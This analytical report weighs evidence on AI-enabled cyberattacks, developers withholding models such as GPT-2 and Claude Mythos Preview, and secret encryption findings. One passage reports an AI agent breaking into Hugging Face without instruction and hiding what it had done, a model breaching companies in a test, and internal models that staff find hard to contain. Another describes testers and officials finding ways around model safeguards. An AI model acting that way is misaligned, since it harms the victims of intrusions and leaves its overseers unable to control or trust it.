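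Some attackers use open-source programs that security professionals can also use to test their own networks. Google found attackers using one such program, CAIRN, against organisations including a US aerospace company, and another, PentAGI, to look for weaknesses across Asia.

### More exploited zero-days

In the same November report, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. In the table, the figures for 2023 to 2025 are monthly averages of the yearly totals in TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*, and Otto reports the 2026 figures.

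| Period | Exploited zero-days per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 7.5 |
| Earlier in 2026 | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 |

The August count was probably not just chance. If exploited zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur less than once in 400 months. But they don't turn up independently, because an attacker may use several in one campaign, and investigators who uncover the campaign add them all to the count together. A few more months of data would make this much clearer.

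Even a lasting rise would not show that AI was the cause. The count covers only attacks that somebody detected, and defenders now have AI too. If they had become twice as good at spotting attacks, the count would have doubled with no change in what attackers did. Software companies and governments may also have looked harder for attacks after the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview raised public concern about AI finding software flaws. The number of exploited zero-days also rose and fell before AI was very good at finding them, including a 22% drop from 2023 to 2024.

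AI might also have raised the count indirectly. An attacker who has kept a flaw secret for years has a reason to use it now, because a defender with a good AI model could find and fix it at any time. If attackers acted for this reason, AI would have caused the August figure without finding or exploiting any of the 22 flaws, and the rise might be temporary.

To show that AI caused the rise from eight a month to 22, investigators would have to examine the exploits one by one and estimate how many came from AI. At least one probably did. A member of Google's team wrote in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026) that Google had for the first time caught criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, but one exploit can't explain the rise.

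Google gave a different account in September. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days". With AI, studying a published patch may be easier than discovering a new flaw, as exploit_agent's operator seems to have found.

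The September explanation is hard to reconcile with the November count. Seven months at 11 zero-days and one at 22 come to about 99, a monthly rate 65% higher than in 2025. The monthly rate for all exploited flaws rose by 66%. If both counts follow the same rules, zero-days grew about as fast as exploited flaws overall. The counts may well follow different rules, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

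The number of disclosed flaws has grown even faster, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. This increase is mostly less worrying, because makers can repair flaws that have been disclosed. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found one of those flaws, a serious vulnerability in software made by BeyondTrust, whose products control who can log in to a company's computers. Greig reports that a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The discovery helped users who installed the patch straight away, but it left those who waited a week worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, at least until some attacker found it independently.

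### Intrusions that no user asked for

AI systems carried out some recent break-ins without a criminal directing them. In July 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, although no user had asked it to. Otto writes that the agent did not appear to have specific targets, and Mancini describes it as the first case of OpenAI models going beyond people's instructions and hiding what they had done (California later sued OpenAI). In September, Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. These cases differ from the usual picture of dual use, in which people misuse a good tool. Vetting users would not have prevented them, because the people in charge did not want to attack anyone. Preventing similar incidents requires other measures, such as tighter limits on what an agent can reach during a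 test and closer monitoring of what it does. A count of criminals' use of AI would also omit these incidents, and two are too few to show how often such break-ins happen.

### Who writes the reports

Most of what the public knows about AI in cyberattacks comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) pairs its warning with Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses the company's Gemini model to find and fix flaws. Hultquist said that organisations would have to "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. Amazon sells cloud computing and security services. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that attackers misuse, and they also sell models to defenders.

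Their reports can still be true. These companies run the networks and models in question, so they have evidence that nobody else has, and Anthropic probably didn't want to announce that spies had used its product. Readers can give more weight to the specific claims in a report than to the sweeping ones. Google's claim that it found a server with Russian-language code and stolen French data is specific and would be embarrassing if it turned out to be wrong, whereas the claim that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" is closer to advertising.

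The commercial interest probably has more influence on which incidents get published. A security firm that investigates 100 break-ins and finds signs of AI in three has a good reason to write about those three, and readers then learn nothing about the other 97. None of the counts above gives the share of a company's investigated break-ins that involved AI, which would be far more useful than another total.

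Independent confirmation is also scarce. Only 57 of the ledger's 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. Another 201 were reported by just one, and the other 31 are known only through an incident database.

*Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats the espionage campaign as confirmed harm. But the entry draws on news articles that repeat Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic is the only original source. The number of articles can make the case look better established than it is.

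Another problem with databases that accept reports from the public is sampling bias. MIT, which sorts the reports in one such database, the AI Incident Database, notes that some bias is inevitable because reporting is voluntary. People report what strikes them as strange or outrageous, so a deepfake of a film star gets reported many times and a dull, well-written phishing email may never be reported.

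Some victims don't report their losses. Many people who have lost their savings are ashamed, and a company may fear for its reputation. The FBI says that its figure for losses to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, is artificially low because some organisations report no loss. The figure for 2025 was $32 million, excluding lost business and repairs. The 16 AI-related ransomware complaints recorded no losses, but this doesn't mean that ransomware gangs who use AI do no damage.

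The records miss real cases because of shame, ignorance and secrecy, and include doubtful ones because of publicity and loose definitions. There is no reason to think these biases cancel out, and the balance between them can change from year to year.

Better records are possible without new technology. A bank could ask trained staff to examine a random sample of its fraud cases, whether or not the victim mentioned AI, and keep recordings where the law allows. Firms that investigate break-ins could publish how many cases they handled, how many showed signs of AI and what they counted as a sign. If they used the same definition every year, a rise in the percentage of cases showing signs of AI would be much harder to dismiss than 22 zero-days in one August.

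## Case studies: when developers limited or withheld a capability

Complaint records and incident reports cover attacks that happened, but not those a developer may have prevented by withholding a model. This makes it much harder to find out whether withholding a model works. The evidence is mostly a few decisions that companies announced and explained at the time.

### GPT-2 and Voice Engine

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in passable English, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI made the decision alone. Other researchers had to wait to study the full model, and some of them accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity.

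OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay therefore held back anyone with that much money and skill for about six months. GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to a criminal, but the fear of misuse was reasonable, if early, because by 2024 newer models were writing phishing emails that got as many clicks as those written by human experts.

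In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a tool that could clone a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave it to a few partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. One partner, a US health system, used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. OpenAI feared misuse in an election year, and it had still not released the tool to the public a year after describing it.

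Other companies were already selling voice cloning. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned voice of President Biden, made with another company's tool. By 2026, the hospital in Bengaluru could clone its patients' voices with free software. Because other tools were available, OpenAI's restraint probably did little to stop scammers and little harm to most patients.

### Claude Mythos Preview

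Anthropic had a stronger case for restraint in April 2026, because its new model had already found flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), first published on 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

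Anthropic feared that cyberattacks would become much more frequent and destructive if criminals had a model like Mythos Preview, and it expected other developers to build one soon. It decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

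The plan resembles the defender-first window in Commey's model, except that Anthropic never intended to publish the weights. In the long term, it aimed to let the public use models of this class through its own service, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

Everyone else had to wait for the model's other benefits, such as help with programming. When a public model of the same class arrived in June, the payments company Stripe reported using it to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in one day, work it estimated would have taken a team more than two months. This is a customer's account in a product announcement, but it suggests what programmers were missing.

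Anthropic chose the partners itself and kept US officials informed. Most of the named partners were large American companies. This was a sensible way to protect many people quickly, because one repair by Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect millions of computers. But the small hospital from the theory section is protected only if someone there installs the update.

### The first results

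Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update with the same main title as the April announcement. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

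The total of 10,000 comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and its partners. Anthropic gave few details because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it also means outsiders can't check the total.

Open-source software provides better evidence. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them as serious. Human experts, nearly all from six outside security firms, then checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated.

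False alarms had been a common complaint about AI-written bug reports, so 90.6% is impressive. Anthropic calculated that if the same rates held for all 6,202, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The rates might not hold, because Anthropic did not say that it picked the 1,752 at random.

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices. An attacker could have exploited it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. The developers have since fixed the flaw. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because of its use in break-ins, also helped a partner bank stop an impersonator's fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The impersonator had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

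### From discovery to repair

By 22 May, maintainers (the people who look after a program) had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

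Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would make it too low because it leaves out those that take longest to fix.

Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a product based on a weaker public model, customers used the model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

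Anthropic uses a public dashboard to track the flaws it reports in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the figures for reports and patches in May. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November. The table covers flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
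| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers of hundreds of projects together patched about 23 flaws a week, compared with 50 for the defender in the earlier hypothetical example. Anthropic sent them about 149 new reports a week. At 23 patches a week, they would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

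The true backlog is probably smaller than that. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that some real flaws are too minor to fix. But someone has to read each report before rejecting it, so even a false alarm takes time away from repairs.

### The dispute over 217 repairs

The sharpest published criticism of Project Glasswing comes from VulnCheck, a security company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, against 37,966 findings. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

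Garrity took the figure of 217 fixed flaws from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard on the same website gives 629. Neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck explains the difference. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger lists 4,866 flaws as reported and 217 as fixed. The total of 5,083 nearly matches the 5,087 reported flaws on the dashboard, so the ledger probably still lists about 400 fixed flaws as only reported.

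VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity found 442 entries that credit Anthropic in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and software makers usually publish an entry when they have a fix.

The comparison with 37,966 is misleading too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that figure as the number of distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone checked them. Maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing unreported flaws. The fairest figure is the share of reported flaws that they have patched, which is 12%, still low after seven months.

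Both counts also leave out most of what the partners did with their own software. Mozilla's 271 repairs to one version of Firefox outnumber all the fixes in the ledger. Partners found most of the serious flaws, and many of them have large security teams, so they have probably made far more repairs than the open-source maintainers. But Anthropic has published only the number of flaws the partners found. Publishing the total number of repairs would not help attackers, and it would be better evidence than any other figure of whether the project worked.

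Garrity's argument about accuracy is better supported. By November, Anthropic's figure for the share of checked findings that were real had risen to 94.2%. That share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, so it measures whether the model found a real mistake, not whether the report was useful. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl is only one of 680 projects, and it may have few serious flaws left to find because experts have searched its code for years. But if other maintainers are getting similar reports, they are under more pressure than one would infer from the 94.2% figure.

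Anthropic has since passed more of the checking to maintainers. Poireault reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had people check only about 6,000 of them. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic and suits projects with paid staff, but volunteers with little free time may just get a longer list of possible flaws to check.

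### More patches for everyone to install

Users have to install a growing number of patches. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

This helps users who update automatically, but it is harder for factories and hospitals, which have to test each patch in case it stops a machine from working. While they test, they are exposed to attackers who, like exploit_agent's operator, target computers without the newest patches.

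### How models of this class reached the public

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release.

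One week later, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that this was less than three months after Anthropic had found no safeguards sufficient. Separate AI systems check each request to Fable 5, and an older, weaker model usually answers those about hacking, biology or chemistry. Anthropic offered its partners the same underlying model without the cybersecurity restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

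Anthropic reported that testers had failed to find a general way around the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of trying, although the UK's AISI had made some progress in a short test. The company admitted that the filters were too strict. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions would include much of an honest biologist's work.

The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June and passed their last tests that week, or Anthropic may have lowered its standard to release a product. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because Anthropic set the standard, ran most of the tests and earned the revenue.

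On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the danger, but that Anthropic understood officials had learned of a way around the safeguards.

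Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. This argument about marginal risk is good if the facts are right, but the public has only Anthropic's description of the evidence. The company also accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

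Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide (Bove, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

For more than two weeks, an order meant to keep a dangerous tool from foreigners also kept it from American defenders, although Anthropic's older models stayed available. By October, Anthropic had settled on a permanent system with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply for the level that fits their work.

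The public release in June did not end the defenders' head start, because the safeguards still kept most criminals from using the model's hacking skills. By the earlier estimate, the head start would have lasted until about early November, when an open-weight model caught up. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported open-source flaws by then. GPT-5.5's similar results in AISI's tests suggest that Anthropic's lead over other closed models was even shorter.

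### A warning about encryption without the details

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding research findings as well as models. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption and related methods that protect the internet. The companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the affected methods, and the companies are also keeping their techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

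They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and two other US offices had already issued a warning. The three offices said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods that, like HAWK, are designed to resist attack by a quantum computer. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer powerful enough for such an attack. According to the two AI companies, the new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

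#### The case for saying little

A weakness in the mathematics takes much longer to deal with than a flaw in one program, because every organisation that uses the method has to replace it, sometimes in equipment that can't be updated. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years replacing it in their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If they published the details today, attackers could start work immediately, before most defenders could.

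People can also act on the warning without the details, since the advice is to move to the new standards whichever older method turns out to be weak. Saying nothing would have done harm too. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Medical records or state secrets sent today may still be sensitive in ten years, so each month of delay in switching adds to what a future attacker could read.

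*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser argues that rivals could make the same discoveries, so a country that stopped looking would only learn of them last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which gives her argument some support. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

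#### The case against private knowledge

These encryption methods protect everyone, but only a few people know what is wrong with them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, published the day before the companies' statement, Soghoian (2026) complained that the public had to piece the story together from hints. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, had issued one short statement with no technical details. The most useful information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access to the research if they spoke.

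The distrust arises because the NSA not only protects American secrets but also spies on foreign communications, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries don't know about. Nothing in the public record suggests that the agency is using these discoveries this way. But a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya can't check, and has to plan its defences based on what two American companies and their government say.

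Secrecy also made the warning harder to understand. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing" and describes how increasingly alarming rumours spread in the absence of information. On 2 December, an article in the specialist press, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), connected the NSA's advice with different research that Anthropic had published that week. The companies later explained that the government had been referring to the private discoveries, which were unrelated to the published research.

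Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is only partly reassuring, because any such evidence would be among the things the companies are withholding.

The case for hiding the attack methods seems strong, but it is harder to judge whether to hide the names of the affected systems. Naming them would show skilled attackers where to look. It would also help an organisation with hundreds of old systems and a small budget decide which to replace first.

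The companies could reduce the distrust without revealing anything useful to an attacker. For each unpublished software flaw in its ledger, Anthropic posts a *hash*, a short code computed from the full report. The hash doesn't reveal the report, but once the report is public, anyone can check that it matches. The companies could do the same for their cryptography findings, so people could later judge whether the warning was accurate. The joint statement sets no time limit, but the companies could set a date for publication or for a review. Software flaws normally become public after 90 days, which would be too short here.

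#### What Anthropic published in full

Anthropic doesn't keep all such discoveries secret. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company published unrelated work by unreleased Claude models that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Goldwasser notes that the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions". Nobody can use it today, so publishing it carried little risk and let other experts check the work. The same was true of HAWK.

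The government is telling everyone to move quickly to a set of standards, but Anthropic has just become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of two of them over the long term. The advice is still reasonable, because a theoretical attack on the new methods is less worrying than a weakness in the old ones that someone might exploit sooner. It would be unwise, though, to build systems that make the new methods as hard to replace as the old ones.

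#### The official advice

The NSA wrote its guidance for national security systems, but much of it would suit any large organisation. The agency tells operators to list where they use older kinds of encryption, identify equipment that can't be updated, and move to the current version of TLS, the system that protects most web traffic. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. Other US federal agencies must finish the change by 2030, five years earlier than previously planned.

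Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the call for speed. A cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare". The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a measured approach for most others, who also need to keep up their ordinary defences. That seems sensible, because an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need to break any encryption.

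### Staff who doubt that stronger models are safe

The four decisions above concerned what people outside the company might do, but some employees are now more worried about the models themselves. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

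Some of the employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. They are also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

Anthropic's point matters because all the earlier decisions assumed that the danger began with release. The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that it can begin earlier. Internal use could even make mistakes harder to notice, since outside researchers and customers would never see the model. Meanwhile, the company would keep most of the benefit, including faster research on the next model.

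Employees have seen test results that the public hasn't, so their doubts deserve attention. But a news report can't show how many employees share them, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, with published results, would be better evidence, as would tests of the internal models by outside evaluators.

### What would have happened otherwise

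Judging any of these decisions requires knowing what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. The closest evidence comes from GPT-2, because OpenAI eventually released the full model and no wave of misuse followed. But the nine-month delay might have given people time to prepare, and in 2019 nobody had a reliable way to count AI-written spam.

The evidence on Mythos Preview fits opposite conclusions about how dangerous it was and whether restricting access helped. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated. But attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if defenders had fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. Similarly, a supporter of restricted access could say that the 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026 would have been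 40 without it, and a critic could say there would still have been 22, but neither has any evidence of how many there would have been.

The cases are also a biased sample. Each became known because a company announced that it was holding something back, and such announcements make the company look powerful and responsible. Models that developers release without incident or quietly shelve rarely become case studies. The four decisions, about text, voices, software flaws and mathematics, are also too different to average.

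Anthropic could have produced better evidence on open-source software by scanning its 1,000 projects in random order. Researchers could then have compared attacks on the projects scanned first with attacks on those scanned last. So few of the flaws lead to known attacks that 1,000 projects might not have been enough to detect a difference. But the same comparison could have shown how much sooner early access led to repairs, and whether maintainers who received fewer reports at a time fixed a larger share of them.

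## Surveys: how experts, scientists and the public judge the balance

Because so little is known about what would have happened without AI, governments often ask experts and voters for their opinions. The answers depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

### What 272 experts expect to go wrong

Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the *Delphi method* in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In this method, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from having more influence than anyone else, and the repeated rounds let people who misunderstood a question correct themselves.

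The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The team invited some directly, colleagues nominated others, and some nominated themselves.

The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that nobody would take extra precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective ones.

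Without extra precautions, the experts on average saw a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI's "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and hacking, whether through misuse or accident. They put the chance from cyberattacks and weapons at 21%. With extra precautions, both figures fell to 12%. Fraud and scams, which include impersonation, were not among the five most severe risks, and the experts put the chance of catastrophe from them at 5% to 10% with precautions.

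The 21% estimate covers biological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, so an expert who thinks AI-assisted hacking is manageable could still have given a high figure because they feared an engineered virus.

The experts also pictured different harms when they rated fraud. One wrote that AI scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", which adds up to $100 billion over five years. By that method, all the internet crime that Americans report to the FBI would count as a catastrophe at its 2025 rate, without any single disaster. Another expert imagined a criminal manipulating someone with access to a hospital or power grid.

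The lower figures for the second scenario don't show which precautions work, or that any do. The team deliberately kept the description of the precautions short, so each expert could imagine a different set. One expert expected cyberattacks to remain hugely expensive even if defenders had AI too, but thought society could learn to rebuild quickly, as people do in earthquake zones.

The panel may also have been unusually worried, because people who specialise in a danger, or volunteer for a study of it, probably take it more seriously than others. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for disasters far worse than a million deaths, so the figures are hard to compare.

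The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took extra precautions. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining these probabilities into one figure because the risks overlap. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". If the 18 risks were instead independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

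The ranking also changed with the question. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th by severity. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, though only 27% of the experts picked them. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results show what experts think deserves attention, not what will definitely happen.

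The Delphi team asked only about harm, so its results can't show whether the experts thought AI was worth the risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked its expert group about both benefits and risks. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* lists ten priority benefits, including faster scientific progress, higher productivity and better forecasting. It also lists ten priority risks, including more sophisticated cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation, concentrated power, accidents in critical systems, and greater inequality.

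Listing ten benefits and ten risks doesn't show how large each one is. One benefit could outweigh all ten risks, or the reverse. The lists are useful for checking whether a policy has overlooked something.

### Scientists and the seven hours

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

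Google and Google DeepMind, which develop AI for scientists, carried out the study with the research group MIT FutureTech. Google's stake in the results is a reason for caution, but the paper also reports findings unfavorable to AI, such as a shift toward safer research questions.

To say how much time AI saved, a scientist has to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and such guesses can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, when it had added 19%. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

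When scientists estimate how much AI increases their productivity, they may also forget to subtract the time they spend correcting its mistakes. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that checking AI's work cancels out some of the gains.

An average can also hide large differences. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. More than half of workers did not use AI regularly. If the savings are similarly uneven among scientists, the typical scientist saves much less than seven hours.

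Even an accurate count of hours saved wouldn't show how many more problems scientists had solved. A biologist who saves a day on writing and coding may still have to wait a month for cells to grow. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is less helpful in the laboratory.

The growing backlogs fit this explanation, but they are not necessarily a bad sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory used to think of ten ideas a month and test eight. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests 12. Its backlog now grows by eight ideas a month instead of two, but it tests 50% more ideas. A backlog can also grow because many of the AI's ideas are poor, in which case the laboratory has gained little. The maintainers who received Anthropic's bug reports had a similar problem. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count confirmed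 results, preferably in laboratories randomly chosen to get AI earlier or later.

Surveys about the future of science are even further from measuring discoveries. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study came from OpenAI and covered academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, who presumably think better of AI than most of their colleagues. The 250 respondents had to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI and say whether AI would bring it sooner (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Anyone who expected AI to save some time over the decade would agree.

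Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, but only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Scientists could answer OpenAI's question optimistically and the question about quality pessimistically without contradicting themselves, if they expect AI to produce both more discoveries and more careless papers.

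### Companies that suspect a deepfake

Surveys of companies may reveal frauds that victims never report to the police. Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices, surveyed more than 250 US security leaders. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, reports that 74% had encountered a "suspected" deepfake attack in the previous 12 months.

The 74% figure includes suspected attacks, so a company could count any strange call that someone thought might be fake. Listeners also mistook real voices for AI more often in 2026 than in 2021. Some companies will have missed attacks, however, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

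One in four of the affected respondents reported losing over $1 million in a single incident. That would be about 46 companies with combined losses of at least $46 million, more than the FBI recorded in 2025 for all AI-related business email compromise. Companies may not have reported many of their losses to the FBI. But Pindrop's figures also include cleanup costs and staff time spent on the response, and companies that had just lost $1 million to a deepfake may have been more willing to take part in the survey.

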